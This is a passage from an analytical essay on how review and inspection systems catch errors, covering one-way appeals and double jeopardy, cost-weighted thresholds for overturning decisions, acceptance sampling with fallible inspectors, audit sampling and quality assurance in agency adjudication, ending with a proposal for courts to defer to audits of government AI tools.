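| Approvals only | 550 | 105 | 80 | 775 |
| Refusals only | 450 | 80 | 105 | 725 |
| All, with the second screener's answer final | 1,000 | 185 | 185 | 750 |

The last row shows fresh review by an equally able reviewer, which again adds nothing. One-way review can do better because it keeps the useful half of the second screener's work and discards the harmful half, but it does the reverse if it allows changes in the wrong direction. In this model, one direction always gains exactly what the other loses, so an organisation that picks the wrong direction would do better with no review.

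### Which direction to review

The two arrangements give different results only when the screeners disagree. A hierarchy then refuses the project, and a polyarchy approves it. The better arrangement therefore depends on whether a project with one yes and one no is worth having.

Let *g* be the share of projects that are good, *V* the gain from a good project and *L* the loss from a bad one. A good project splits the screeners with probability 2*p*₁(1 − *p*₁), and a bad one with probability 2*p*₂(1 − *p*₂). The factor of two cancels, so the polyarchy wins when

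*gV* × *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) > (1 − *g*)*L* × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)

and the hierarchy wins when the inequality runs the other way. For the screeners above, *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) is 0.16 and *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) is 0.21. With equal stakes, reviewing refusals is the better choice only if more than about 57% of projects are good. If exactly half are good, it is the better choice only if a good project gains at least 1.31 times what a bad one loses.

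*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) reduces this to a simple test when half the projects are good and the stakes are equal. The polyarchy does better if the screeners reject good projects more often than they accept bad ones (*p*₁ + *p*₂ < 1). So it is better to review refusals if the first decision-maker is too strict, and approvals if it is too lenient.

All of this assumes independent errors, which is probably as unrealistic for screeners as it is for judges. If the two screeners' verdicts on projects of the same type have correlation ρ, the share of split decisions is 1 − ρ times what it would be under independence, so a second screener changes nothing when the correlation is perfect. With a correlation of 0.5 for both types, the hierarchy approves 72% of good projects and 19.5% of bad ones, and the polyarchy approves 88% and 40.5%. These rates are halfway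 between those under independence and those of a single screener. The condition for choosing between the two systems stays the same, but the choice makes half as much difference.

Correlation can also reverse the choice if it affects one type of project more than the other. Suppose the same convincing frauds fool both screeners, so that the correlation is 0.5 for bad projects and zero for good ones. In the batch of 1,000 projects, reviewing approvals now produces only about 53 recoveries but still produces 80 wrongful reversals, so accuracy falls even though each screener is as accurate as before.

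Organisations can also use a rule between these two extremes. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) studies committees of *n* members that approve a project if at least *k* vote for it. Such a committee is equivalent to a hierarchy when *k* = *n* and to a polyarchy when *k* = 1. It should require more votes when the pool of projects is worse. If three screeners each approve 80% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, a majority vote approves 89.6% of good projects and 21.6% of bad ones, which is better than a single screener on both measures.

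Escalation reaches the same result with less screening. Two screeners look at everything, and a third looks only at the 370 projects in 1,000 on which they disagree. This produces 840 right decisions, compared with 775 for reviewing approvals alone. Sah and Stiglitz also show that mixing hierarchies and polyarchies in enough layers would bring errors arbitrarily close to zero, and that only the cost of screening prevents this. But that result also requires the screeners' errors to be independent.

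### A ten-to-one weight doesn't settle the matter

In a criminal court, "approving a project" corresponds to convicting a defendant. Letting only defendants appeal creates a hierarchy for convictions, and letting only prosecutors appeal would create a polyarchy. The trial already demands proof beyond reasonable doubt, so most of its errors are probably false acquittals. Someone who accepts Blackstone's ratio therefore might not want acquittals to be final.

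In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 defendants are guilty, and a trial convicts 80% of the guilty and 2% of the innocent. It acquits 160 guilty people and 196 innocent ones. If everyone acquitted faced a second, independent trial with the same error rates, it would convict 128 more guilty people and about four more innocent ones, or about 32 guilty people for each innocent one. Someone who thinks a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal should accept the second trial, whereas someone who shares Franklin's ratio of a hundred should reject it.

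The example probably overstates how many guilty people a second trial would convict, because if the evidence was weak the first time, another jury may well acquit again. The example also leaves out the strain of being tried twice, which 196 innocent people would go through. Black's opinion in *Green* began with that hardship, which supports the bar on retrials better than Blackstone's ratio does.

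### How one-way review changes the first decision

The model keeps the screeners' error rates fixed, but people behave differently when they know who can appeal. Khanna (2001) examined this in *How Does Double Jeopardy Help Defendants?* Prosecutors with only one chance at a conviction may spend more on the trial than they would if they could appeal. That extra effort may convict some innocent people. It can also force defendants to spend more on lawyers, so barring prosecutors from appealing may not save defendants money.

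Suppose the bar on appeals spares one innocent defendant in a hundred from conviction at a retrial. If it also makes prosecutors push hard enough to convict one more in a hundred at the first trial, innocent defendants are no safer. Khanna didn't claim that the effects cancel out like this, and he expected them to be small. He concluded that fewer errors and lower costs may not be enough to justify the asymmetry, and suggested looking at other benefits, such as restraining prosecutors who act out of self-interest or for political reasons.

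Trial judges may also adjust to one-way review. According to Steinglass's summary, Stith (1990) predicted in *The Risk of Legal Error in Criminal Cases* that judges would usually decide close questions in the defendant's favour. A ruling for the prosecution can lead to a reversal, while a ruling for the defence can't if the trial ends in acquittal. One-way review would then tilt the trial judge's rulings towards the defendant too. This tilt would be hard to detect, because nobody could appeal against the rulings that showed it.

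### What one-way appeals do to the law

Appeal courts also make rules for later cases, but they can base them only on the cases they see. Stith gives the example of confessions, which a jury may hear only if they were voluntary. Defendants seldom appeal over a plainly voluntary confession, so appeal judges see mostly doubtful ones and may mistake the more doubtful of these for involuntary. Each such mistake sets a precedent that favours the defence. If a trial judge wrongly excludes a confession and the jury acquits, no appeal corrects the judge's view of the law.

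Federal sentencing suggests that the law can also drift in the opposite direction. Defendants bring 99% of appeals against sentences, but Truesdale (2017), in *Pro-Prosecution Doctrinal Drift in Criminal Sentencing*, found that the law was moving in the prosecution's favor. Prosecutors can appeal lenient sentences, but they can choose not to when they fear that the appeal court would endorse the judge's reasoning and make it binding. Defendants appeal harsh sentences, and the appeal courts, which defer to the sentencing judge, usually uphold them. As a result, the published cases are largely ones in which a harsh sentence was upheld.

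In both accounts, one-sided appeals distort precedent, but the direction differs because appeal courts can treat these cases differently. The law moves toward the side that appeals if the courts often reverse decisions, and toward the other side if they usually uphold them.

A legal system can correct some of this without putting anyone on trial again. Since 1972, the Attorney General in England has been able to refer a point of law to the Court of Appeal after an acquittal. The court's answer guides later cases, but the acquittal stands. Kansas allows similar appeals on questions of statewide importance. Steinglass doubts that such appeals would be enough of a counterweight, because judges have less at stake in clarifying a rule than in sparing someone prison. Even so, these appeals address the objection about precedent more directly than retrials do, because they correct the law without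 changing the defendant's outcome.

### Whose error counts as the worse one

One-way review requires deciding which error is worse, and the answer often depends on whom that error hurts. If a second panel checks only a parole board's decisions to release, it protects the public from dangerous people but keeps some harmless prisoners inside. Checking only refusals protects prisoners but releases more dangerous people. Factories have long had names for both risks: the producer's risk is having a good batch rejected, and the consumer's risk is receiving a bad one. A benefits office that hears appeals only from people it has refused is also treating wrongful refusals as the worse error, perhaps without noticing.

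Critics of the American rule argue that courts have chosen the wrong side to protect, or at least protect it too much. Laudan (2012), in *Double Jeopardy and False Acquittals*, quotes the constitutional scholar Akhil Amar, who described the protection of mistaken acquittals as "an arbitrary windfall to the guilty". False acquittals can also have innocent victims, because a guilty person who is acquitted may go on to hurt someone else. In *Double Jeopardy Law Made Simple* (2024), Amar argues that current law gives some defendants windfalls and others less than they deserve.

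Defenders can reply that wrongful convictions do more certain harm. The state takes years from an innocent prisoner, while someone wrongly acquitted may never offend again. But this is a reason to give wrongful convictions more weight, not to ignore wrongful acquittals. *Adjudication Error, Finality, and Asymmetry in the Criminal Law* argues that courts should try to correct both errors while giving some priority to wrongful convictions.

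England's evidence gate is one way of doing this. In the invented example, suppose compelling new evidence later turns up against 16 of the 160 guilty people the court acquitted, and compelling but misleading evidence turns up against one of the 196 innocent people it acquitted. The gate would allow 17 retrials instead of 356. It would not allow one in a case like *Fong Foo*, in which the judge's mistake was plain from the start and a retrial would have needed no new evidence. Canada's rule covers that kind of case, but it also allowed the appeal that led to Morin's conviction.

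## Setting the bar by costs and error rates

Statisticians and economists try to quantify how much more weight wrongful convictions deserve than wrongful acquittals. In their view, how sure a reviewer should be before overturning a decision depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is and how often the first decision is right, so no single standard of review is right for every situation.

### How sure a reviewer needs to be

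Suppose a question has only two possible answers. Let C_rev be the cost of a wrongful reversal and C_miss the cost of a missed error, meaning a wrong decision that the review leaves in place. After looking at the case, the reviewer puts the probability that the first decision is wrong at *q*.

If the reviewer overturns the decision, the result is wrong only if the first decision was right, so the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C_rev. If the reviewer lets it stand, the expected cost is *q* × C_miss. Overturning is cheaper when *q* × C_miss is larger than (1 − *q*) × C_rev, which rearranges to

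*q* > C_rev/(C_rev + C_miss)

If both kinds of error do equal harm, the reviewer should overturn the first decision whenever it is more likely wrong than right. Suppose instead that an inspector is checking a batch of baby food that the factory has passed, and selling a contaminated batch would do ten times as much harm as destroying a good one. The inspector should stop the batch if the chance of contamination is above 1/11, or about 9%. Blackstone's ratio can be read to mean that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, in which case a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

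Reviewers can easily overestimate *q* if they think only about what they have found and forget how reliable the first decisions are. It helps to separate the two. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the reviewer's evidence. It is the probability of seeing that evidence if the first decision is wrong, divided by the probability of seeing it if the first decision is right. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the first decision is wrong equal the likelihood ratio times (1 − *a*)/*a*, where *a* is base accuracy. The reviewer should therefore overturn when

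likelihood ratio > (*a*/(1 − *a*)) × (C_rev/C_miss)

The first factor on the right is the break-even ratio, and the second adjusts it for costs.

| Base accuracy | Bar if a missed error costs ten times as much | Bar with equal costs | Bar if a wrongful reversal costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 4 | 40 |
| 95% | 1.9 | 19 | 190 |
| 99% | 9.9 | 99 | 990 |

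If 95% of first decisions are correct and a missed error does as much harm as a wrongful reversal, the reviewer needs evidence that is 19 times as likely to turn up when the decision is wrong as when it is right. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful reversal, 1.9 times as likely is enough. If the required ratio is below 1, the reviewer should overturn the first decision even when the evidence slightly favours it.

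The break-even ratio applies to a reviewer's whole record, while this bar applies to each case, so a reviewer can meet the ratio overall and still overturn decisions on evidence that falls below the bar. Suppose a reviewer looks at 2,000 decisions, of which 1,900 are right. The reviewer has strong doubts about 60 of the 100 wrong decisions and 19 of the right ones, and mild doubts about another 20 wrong decisions and 38 right ones. Overturning on any doubt gives 80 recoveries and 57 wrongful reversals, a net gain of 23 right decisions. But strong doubts have a likelihood ratio of 60, while mild doubts have a ratio of only 10, below the bar of 19. Overturning only on strong doubts gives 60 recoveries and 19 wrongful reversals, a net gain of 41. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful reversal, the bar drops to 1.9, and the reviewer should overturn on mild doubts too.

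### When overturning may not repair the error

When there are more than two possible answers, the reviewer repairs only a share *s* of the wrong decisions it overturns, so the rule needs a correction. If a new error costs as much as the old one, the benefit of overturning a wrong decision shrinks to *s* × C_miss, and the threshold becomes

*q* > C_rev/(C_rev + *s* × C_miss)

The bar for the likelihood ratio also rises, by a factor of 1/*s*. If the reviewer repairs half of the errors it overturns and the costs are equal, *q* must exceed two thirds. At 95% accuracy, the likelihood ratio must then exceed 38 instead of 19.

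For example, a doctor might be 60% sure that a colleague's diagnosis is wrong but have only a 50% chance of finding the right one if it is. The colleague's diagnosis then has a 40% chance of being right, while the doctor's new diagnosis would have a 30% chance. The doctor should keep the original for now, although it is probably wrong, and order more tests.

### Acceptance sampling

Factories have used this kind of reasoning for decades, and they can often put figures on their costs and errors. In acceptance sampling, a supplier decides that a lot, or batch of items, is fit to send, and the customer then inspects a random sample and accepts or rejects the whole lot. Vandenbemden's *Brief History of ANSI/ASQ Z1.4* traces the method's basic ideas to Harold Dodge and his colleagues at Bell Laboratories. The US military used it to test bullets during the Second World War. According to NIST, the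 US standards institute, testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but shipping them untested would have risked failures in battle.

Khan and Duffuaa (2002), in *Effect of Inspection Errors on the Performance of Inspection Plans*, used a plan with lots of 4,000 items. The customer inspects 150 of them and accepts the lot if no more than five are defective. Under this plan, the customer accepts a lot about 92% of the time if 2% of its items are defective, and about 11% of the time if 6% are. The plan's operating characteristic curve plots the chance of acceptance against the true defect rate. A perfect plan would accept every lot up to an agreed defect rate and none above it, but the curve for a plan based on a sample can only fall gradually.

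If the two sides agree that a 2% defect rate is acceptable and 6% is not, the producer's risk of having a good lot rejected is about 8%, and the consumer's risk of receiving a bad one is about 11%. Allowing more defects in the sample lowers the producer's risk and raises the consumer's. A bigger sample can lower both risks but costs more.

The customer also has to decide what to do with rejected lots. ASTM, a technical standards body, describes rectifying inspection, in which inspectors check every item in a rejected lot and remove the defective ones. Average outgoing quality is the share of items still defective after this process, averaged over many lots. If the inspectors never err and good items replace the defective ones, Khan and Duffuaa's plan turns lots that are 2% defective into output that is 1.8% defective. Lots that are 3% defective come out at 2.0%, which is about the worst the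 plan produces. Lots that are 8% defective come out at 0.1%, because nearly all of them fail the sample test and are fully inspected. The customer then receives few defective items even from a very bad supplier, but has to inspect about 3,900 of every 4,000.

### When the inspector makes mistakes

Early sampling plans assumed that inspectors never make mistakes. Collins, Case and Bennett dropped this assumption in *The Effects of Inspection Error on Single Sampling Plans* (1973). An inspector can reject a good item, with probability *e*₁, or accept a defective one, with probability *e*₂. If the true defect rate is *p*, the rate that the inspector sees is

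*p*(1 − *e*₂) + (1 − *p*)*e*₁

Khan and Duffuaa used error rates from that work: 1% of good items rejected and 15% of defects missed. At those rates, a lot that is 2% defective looks 2.7% defective.

| True defect rate | Chance of acceptance with a perfect inspector | Chance with the inspector who errs |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.6% | 94.0% |
| 2% | 91.8% | 78.4% |
| 4% | 44.2% | 35.8% |
| 6% | 10.8% | 10.5% |
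| 8% | 1.7% | 2.2% |

The inspector's mistakes flatten the curve, so the plan separates good lots from bad ones less reliably. False alarms account for most of this loss here, because good items far outnumber defective ones. Lots with a defect rate below 6.25% look worse than they are, and lots above that rate look better. The producer's risk at a 2% defect rate rises from 8% to 22%, and the average number of items inspected per lot roughly doubles, from about 465 to 980.

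Case, Bennett and Schmidt (1975) studied how inspector errors affect average outgoing quality. With a perfect inspector, the very bad supplier's lots went from 8% defective to 0.1%. An inspector who misses 15% of defects still checks nearly every item but leaves about 1.3% of the output defective. *Statistically and economically based attribute acceptance sampling models with inspection errors* (1974), a dissertation from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, also examined the extra cost of using a plan designed for perfect inspectors when the real ones err.

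### Which items to inspect again

In a hypothetical factory, an inspector checks every item in a batch of 1,000, of which 20 (2%) are defective. The inspector rejects 17 of the defective items (85%) and about 20 of the 980 good ones (2%). More than half of the rejected items are therefore good, even though the inspector passes 98% of the good ones.

Inspection reduces the number of defective items the factory ships from 20 to three, but the factory also throws away about 20 good ones, so the total number of mistakes rises slightly. Before counting the inspector's wages, inspection is worth doing only if a missed defect costs more than about 1.15 times as much as a lost good item.

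The factory could add a second inspector with the same error rates, who either checks what the first accepted or checks what the first rejected. Assuming independent errors, the results are:

| | Inspections | Defective items shipped | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inspection | 1,000 | 3 | about 20 |
| Accepted items inspected again | about 1,963 | about 0.5 | about 39 |
| Rejected items inspected again | about 1,037 | about 5.6 | about 0.4 |

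Inspecting the accepted items again catches about 2.5 more defects but loses another 19 good items. Leaving aside the cost of the inspections, this is worthwhile only if a missed defect costs at least 7.5 times as much as a lost good item. If the ratio is lower, the factory should inspect the rejected items again instead, which saves about 19 good items but accepts about 2.5 more defects.

Rechecking the 37 rejected items costs less than rechecking the 963 accepted ones. If a lost good item costs $10 and an inspection costs 50 cents, rechecking the accepted items costs about $264 for each extra defect caught. That would be far too much for a pencil maker, but a maker of aircraft parts might consider it cheap.

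For this reason manufacturers often inspect critical components several times. *Impact of inspection errors on the performance measures* (Duffuaa and Khan, 2005) models an inspection plan for parts such as those in aircraft and space shuttles. Each inspector in a series checks one feature and classifies the part as good, scrap or in need of rework. Accepted parts go through the series again, and the manufacturer chooses the number of rounds that minimises the total cost of inspections, false rejections and false acceptances per accepted part.

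Each extra round of inspection is harder to justify. In the batch of 1,000, a third inspection of the accepted items would catch about 0.4 of a defect and lose another 19 good items, so it would be worthwhile only if a missed defect cost about 49 times as much as a lost good item. The first two rounds have removed almost all the defects, but the third inspector would still reject just as many good items by mistake.

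Another option is to have several inspectors check every item and combine their verdicts. *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors* (Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini, 2025) models five inspectors of high-fashion garments, two of them experts and three less reliable. In the scenario with moderate error rates, the five wrongly reject between 6% and 30% of good garments and miss between 5.5% and 44.5% of defective ones.

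If all five inspectors must approve a garment, they reject about 66% of good garments. If a majority is enough, they reject only about 4% of good garments and miss about 7% of defective ones, which is close to the two experts' performance even though the other three inspectors are weaker. Maisano and colleagues found that majority voting keeps the operating characteristic curve close to that of a perfect inspector unless error rates are very high, while requiring unanimity makes inspection far too strict unless error rates are very low. However, they made up the error rates and assumed that the inspectors err independently.

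### Inspecting everything or nothing

A customer also has to decide whether to inspect incoming parts at all. *Inspecting Supplier Material* (SPC for Excel, 2005) explains a rule for this from W. Edwards Deming, the American statistician who taught quality control to Japanese manufacturers. The rule divides the cost of inspecting one part (*k*₁) by the cost of repairing the final product if a defective part gets into it (*k*₂). The customer should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above *k*₁/*k*₂, and none if it is below.

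In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. A bad circuit cost $30 to fix once it was inside a television, so testing saved money only if more than 1% of circuits were bad. The actual rate was 0.015%, so each test saved less than half a cent in expected repairs. With 60 circuits in a set, the company wasted nearly $18 per television. In another example, checking a department store transaction cost 25 cents and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even error rate was 0.05%. The actual rate was 0.1%, so the store was better off checking every transaction.

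The answer is all or none because the supplier's process is assumed to be stable, so every part has the same chance of being defective. Whatever is cheaper for one part is therefore cheaper for all. The customer already knows the defect rate, and each part is independent of the others, so finding three bad parts in a sample is not evidence about the parts outside it. Under these conditions, the customer has no reason to use an acceptance sampling plan. Sampling is useful when some lots are worse than others, because a bad sample is then evidence of a bad lot.

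Customers therefore still need to inspect enough to know that the process is stable. In the early 1980s, Ford dealt with this by requiring its suppliers to show that their processes were stable, according to the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans*. Deming hoped that better processes would eventually make full inspection unnecessary, but Papadakis analysed several manufacturing cases and found that some processes did not improve enough over a long period, so full inspection had to continue.

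The rule also assumes that inspectors don't make mistakes. Suppose the department store's checker catches only 85% of mistakes and questions 2% of correct transactions, and sorting out each false alarm costs $10. Checking a transaction then saves 42.5 cents on average but costs about 45 cents, including the false alarms. The store should therefore check nothing, although under Deming's rule it would check everything.

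### Why auditors worry more about accepting than rejecting

Auditors also draw conclusions from samples. To check whether a company's customers owe it $10 million, an auditor might examine a hundred invoices. Auditing standards distinguish two possible errors. Incorrect acceptance means concluding that the figure is sound when it is materially wrong, meaning wrong by enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. Incorrect rejection means concluding that the figure is materially wrong when it is sound.

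International Standard on Auditing 530 makes incorrect acceptance the auditor's main concern. When a sample wrongly suggests that a figure is right, the auditor may stop looking and sign off on false accounts, which can mislead investors and lenders. Incorrect rejection, where a sample wrongly suggests a problem, mostly wastes time, because the auditor will usually do more work and discover that the figure was right.

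How much harm a mistake does therefore depends on what happens next. An auditor can risk false alarms because further work normally follows, but someone whose verdict is final can't. Later checks can also make missed errors less serious. US auditing standards illustrate this by multiplying the chances that each check misses an error. Suppose an auditor wants at most a 5% chance of missing a material error that is present in the accounts. If the company's own controls have a 50% chance of missing it, and so do the auditor's other tests, the auditor's sample can have a 20% chance of missing it, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 5%. This again assumes that the checks fail independently, which is doubtful if a dishonest manager is trying to defeat all of them.

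### How the bar changes behaviour

The calculations so far assume a fixed set of cases and show how to decide them at the lowest cost. The economist and law professor Louis Kaplow argued in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that this leaves out much of what a legal standard does. If courts require less evidence to hold someone liable, they deter more harmful acts, but they also discourage harmless or useful acts that might look harmful in court, an effect Kaplow called chilling. He thought the burden of proof should depend on how much deterrence and chilling a change in it would produce.

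Suppose a regulator fines companies for cutting prices to drive rivals out of business, and it is considering a lower burden of proof. Each year, the lower burden would prevent ten of these campaigns, each of which would do $1 million of harm, but it would also deter 30 honest price cuts, each worth $500,000 to the public. The change would prevent $10 million of harm and lose $15 million of benefits, so the regulator should keep the higher burden. This could be true even if most of the additional companies it fined were guilty, because a count of wrong verdicts leaves out the price cuts that companies were deterred from making.

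In other areas, the balance could favour a lower burden of proof. If hardly anyone would give up a useful activity for fear of a mistaken fine, it might make sense to fine people who are probably innocent. Many people would find that unjust, which is a serious problem for any theory that judges a verdict only by its consequences.

Kaplow's argument also complicates the formula for overturning decisions, because the value of *q* in a given case depends partly on what kinds of cases people bring and how they behave, and both may change when the bar moves. For its calculation, the regulator must also estimate how many honest price cuts companies would abandon, which is much harder than finding out what a television repair costs.

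### Working with unknown costs

The main objection to setting the bar by numbers is that people seldom know the numbers. In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, Deming (1975) argued that nobody can put a dollar value on an unhappy customer and the business lost as a result. He suspected that if Japanese manufacturers had relied on cost-benefit analysis in 1949, they would have rejected statistical quality control or still been studying the question. Although he doubted that everything could be priced, he thought managers should balance two kinds of mistake. He recommended control charts because they help workers avoid both adjusting a machine needlessly and failing to adjust it when necessary.

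Base accuracy can be just as hard to establish, because someone has to determine the right answer in a sample of the cases that reach the reviewer. If 95% of all decisions are right but only 80% of appealed decisions are, the bar with equal costs is 4 (80/20) instead of 19 (95/5).

Supporters of the approach reply that every fixed standard already implies values for these numbers. Under fresh review, a reviewer who starts from even odds will overturn whenever the evidence slightly favours an error, meaning at a likelihood ratio just above 1. If the first decisions are 95% accurate, that makes sense only if a missed error is 19 times as bad as a wrongful reversal. A reviewer who overturns only when 90% sure treats a wrongful reversal as nine times as bad as a missed error. Few defenders of these standards have said they believe those ratios.

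Rough figures are often enough to act on. A reviewer who can't say exactly how bad either mistake is may still be able to say whether one is twice as bad as the other. In the example of 2,000 decisions, the reviewer's strong doubts had a likelihood ratio of 60. If 95% of the original decisions are correct, the reviewer should act on those doubts unless a wrongful reversal is more than about three times as bad as a missed error. The mild doubts had a likelihood ratio of 10, so the reviewer should act on them only if a missed error is at least 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful reversal.

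An organisation can use rough figures to choose a standard, tell its reviewers to apply it, and revisit it when base accuracy changes. Reviewers then don't need to redo the calculation in every case. If they could pick their own costs each time, they could justify almost any result, and the people affected couldn't predict what they would do. Where the figures are uncertain, Duffuaa and Khan recommend getting better estimates or repeating the calculation with a range of values. If the same standard comes out best across the whole range, the organisation doesn't need exact costs. If the best standard varies, the organisation at least learns which figure is worth measuring.

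## Review as a way to improve later decisions

The arguments so far have mostly concerned how review affects the decision being reviewed. Some engineers, lawyers and economists think review is valuable mainly for its effect on later decisions, because people learn from it or are more careful when they expect it. If so, a review system could be worth having even if it never corrected a decision. It could also correct thousands of decisions and still be a poor system if the same mistakes kept coming back.

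### Chance variation and real faults

Learning from errors is hard because many errors have no particular cause. Walter Shewhart, a physicist at Bell Laboratories, invented the control chart in the 1920s to deal with this problem. He saw that some variation in a factory's output comes from many small influences that are always present, such as slight differences in raw material. Other variation has a specific cause, such as a worn tool, that someone can find and remove. A manager can therefore mistake chance variation for a fault, or the reverse.

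Suppose a benefits agency checks 200 decisions by each of its 50 examiners, who are all equally good and get 10% of cases wrong. They will average 20 errors each, with a standard deviation of about 4.2, and about two of the 50 will make 28 errors or more by bad luck. If their manager sends those two for retraining, their figures will probably improve next time, as they would have without it, and the manager may conclude that the training worked.

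On a control chart, the limits usually lie three standard deviations above and below the average, and managers look for a specific cause only when a result falls outside them. Here the upper limit is just under 33 errors, so an examiner with 40 is almost certainly doing something different from the others. If 20 errors are too many, the agency has to change something that affects every examiner, such as the application form or the rules, because blaming individuals won't help.

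Deming used a funnel to show what happens when people react to every error. He dropped marbles through it towards a target on a table, and they scattered around the target. The scatter stayed the same when he left the funnel alone, but got worse when he moved it after each drop to compensate for the last miss.

The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. Put the target at zero and the funnel at *f*ₜ, and let *e*ₜ be the random error on each drop, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². The errors are independent. The marble lands at

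*x*ₜ = *f*ₜ + *e*ₜ

To compensate, the operator moves the funnel by −*x*ₜ. Its new position is

*f*ₜ₊₁ = *f*ₜ − *x*ₜ = −*e*ₜ

so the next marble lands at

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *e*ₜ₊₁ − *e*ₜ

Each marble now misses the target by its own random error minus the previous marble's random error. These errors are independent, so their variances add to 2σ², twice what the variance would have been if the operator had left a well-aimed funnel alone.

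Compensating after every drop can still help if the funnel is badly aimed. If the funnel is off target by *b*, leaving it alone gives an average squared miss of σ² + *b*², so compensating is better when *b* is larger than σ. It is better still to drop *n* marbles, work out their average position and move the funnel once. The average squared miss is then σ² + σ²/*n*, which for 25 marbles is only 4% more than with a perfectly aimed funnel.

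Reversing a wrong decision corrects that case without changing how the examiner decides later ones. But a reviewer who tells an examiner to be stricter after one undeserved grant, and more lenient after one undeserved refusal, is adjusting the process in response to single results, which Deming warned against. Unless a single case reveals an obvious fault, reviewers who want to improve later decisions should look at a batch of cases before asking anyone to change.

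### Quality assurance in mass adjudication

US government agencies decide enough cases to look for patterns in this way. In 2018, about 1,500 judges at the Social Security Administration disposed of more than 750,000 cases, or roughly 500 each. In *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021) quote one of the agency's judges as saying, "If productivity increases, quality decreases."

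The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) is a federal body that advises agencies on procedure. Its *Quality Assurance Systems in the Adjudication of Claims of Entitlement to Benefits* (1973) recommends that agencies set standards for accurate, timely and fair decisions, continuously check their decisions against them, and use the results to find out what needs improving. Statistics from these checks should show which office or person made the errors, and should separate bad reasoning from a failure to gather evidence. The law professor Jerry Mashaw drew the general principles in his supporting report (Mashaw 1973) from programmes that included disability benefits and veterans' pensions.

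Mashaw concluded that the outcome of a claim depended more on who decided it than on the facts, and that individual appeals did very little about systematic error. A speaker recalled both findings at a symposium on agency decisions (ACUS 2020, transcript).

Appeals do so little partly because many people with good grounds never appeal. Ho, Marcus and Ray point out that whether the government detains an immigrant affects the chance of an appeal, however flawed the original ruling. In *The New Due Process*, Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer (2026) describe the same problem in state courts, where landlords and debt buyers with lawyers sue tenants and debtors who have none. The defendants usually have a right to a hearing and an appeal, but many can't make meaningful use of either. They argue that judges should draw out the relevant facts themselves, and that courts should monitor their own decisions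 to reduce errors across the system.

Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and gets 10,000 wrong. If 1,500 of the people affected appeal and two thirds of them win, appeals correct 1,000 errors. If reviewers also examine a random sample and find that 30% of the errors come from one badly worded instruction, rewriting it would prevent about 3,000 errors a year. Reviewers can do this without overturning any decisions, so they don't risk reversing correct ones, but a bad new instruction could cause errors in thousands of decisions that would have been right.

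Agencies may not learn this much from quality assurance. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, which hears US veterans' appeals over benefits, ran a programme that researchers could treat as an experiment because a computer randomly picked which draft decisions a team of full-time lawyers would review. If the lawyers found a legal error, they wrote a memo asking the judge to correct the draft. One of the programme's stated goals was to reduce the number of cases that higher courts sent back.

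Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, studied nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases from 2003 to 2016. The lawyers had reviewed between 5% and 10% of them, chosen at random, so the other cases showed what would have happened without review. Reviewed decisions were about as likely as unreviewed ones to be appealed and to be sent back by the courts. The estimates were precise, so a small sample doesn't explain the lack of a difference.

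The Board used the same programme to measure its accuracy, and the researchers think this is why the programme failed. When a team's findings determine the organisation's score, every error it reports makes the organisation look worse. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress and other overseers. Ames had headed the office that ran it. In 2018 the Board decided 85,288 cases, 62% more than the year before, and reported that 94% of its decisions were free of legal mistakes. The researchers dispute that figure in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*.

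The Board has since changed its procedures. GAO, the auditing agency of the US Congress, had recommended that the Board's chairman monitor what judges do with the feedback they receive, including whether they correct the errors. GAO now considers that recommendation implemented.

The veterans' study is strong evidence that reviewing a draft decision did not improve that decision, but weaker evidence about the effect on later ones. If the memos had taught judges to avoid certain errors, their unreviewed cases would have improved too, and comparing reviewed with unreviewed cases would not have revealed the benefit. To detect learning, researchers need to assign review to some decision-makers and withhold it from others.

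Daniel Ho's *Does Peer Review Work?* (2017) describes a trial of peer review among food inspectors in Seattle and the surrounding county. The health department randomly assigned half its inspectors to about four months of peer review. These inspectors visited restaurants in pairs, recorded violations separately and then discussed their differences. Although they had seen the same kitchens, they disagreed in 60% of these inspections. The department used the disagreements to decide which parts of the health code needed clearer guidance.

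Ho then looked at inspections that inspectors in both groups did alone. Those in the peer-review group recorded 17% to 19% more violations than the others and seemed to become more consistent with each other. The increase could mean that they were noticing more or that they had become harsher, and the trial had no error-free inspections to compare theirs with. But the effect appeared in inspections that nobody had reviewed, which is what supporters of this kind of review hope for.

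The inspectors also had less reason to hide mistakes than the veterans' board did, since their disagreements led to training and guidance instead of a score reported to Congress. ACUS's *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021) suggests that agencies consider peer review. It also advises them not to judge quality by appealed cases alone, because those may not be typical.

### Reviewing the system that made the decision

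Courts could apply the same idea to decisions that government agencies make with the help of AI. US federal agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 that the government classed as high-impact. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes a standard called "deference to audit". Judges would check whether an agency had properly audited its AI tools against set standards of accuracy, fairness and quality, and would defer to the agency if it had. Deference under the old *Chevron* doctrine didn't depend on how often an agency's decisions were right.

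Caputo would also require agencies to keep a file on each system, documenting its purpose, how they tested and monitored it, and which version they used. If an agency changed a model enough to effectively change the rule it applied, the agency would have to go through a new legal process. He expects the approach to save work because one evaluation of a system can serve for many decisions. A court that reviews every decision separately has more work as the number of decisions grows.

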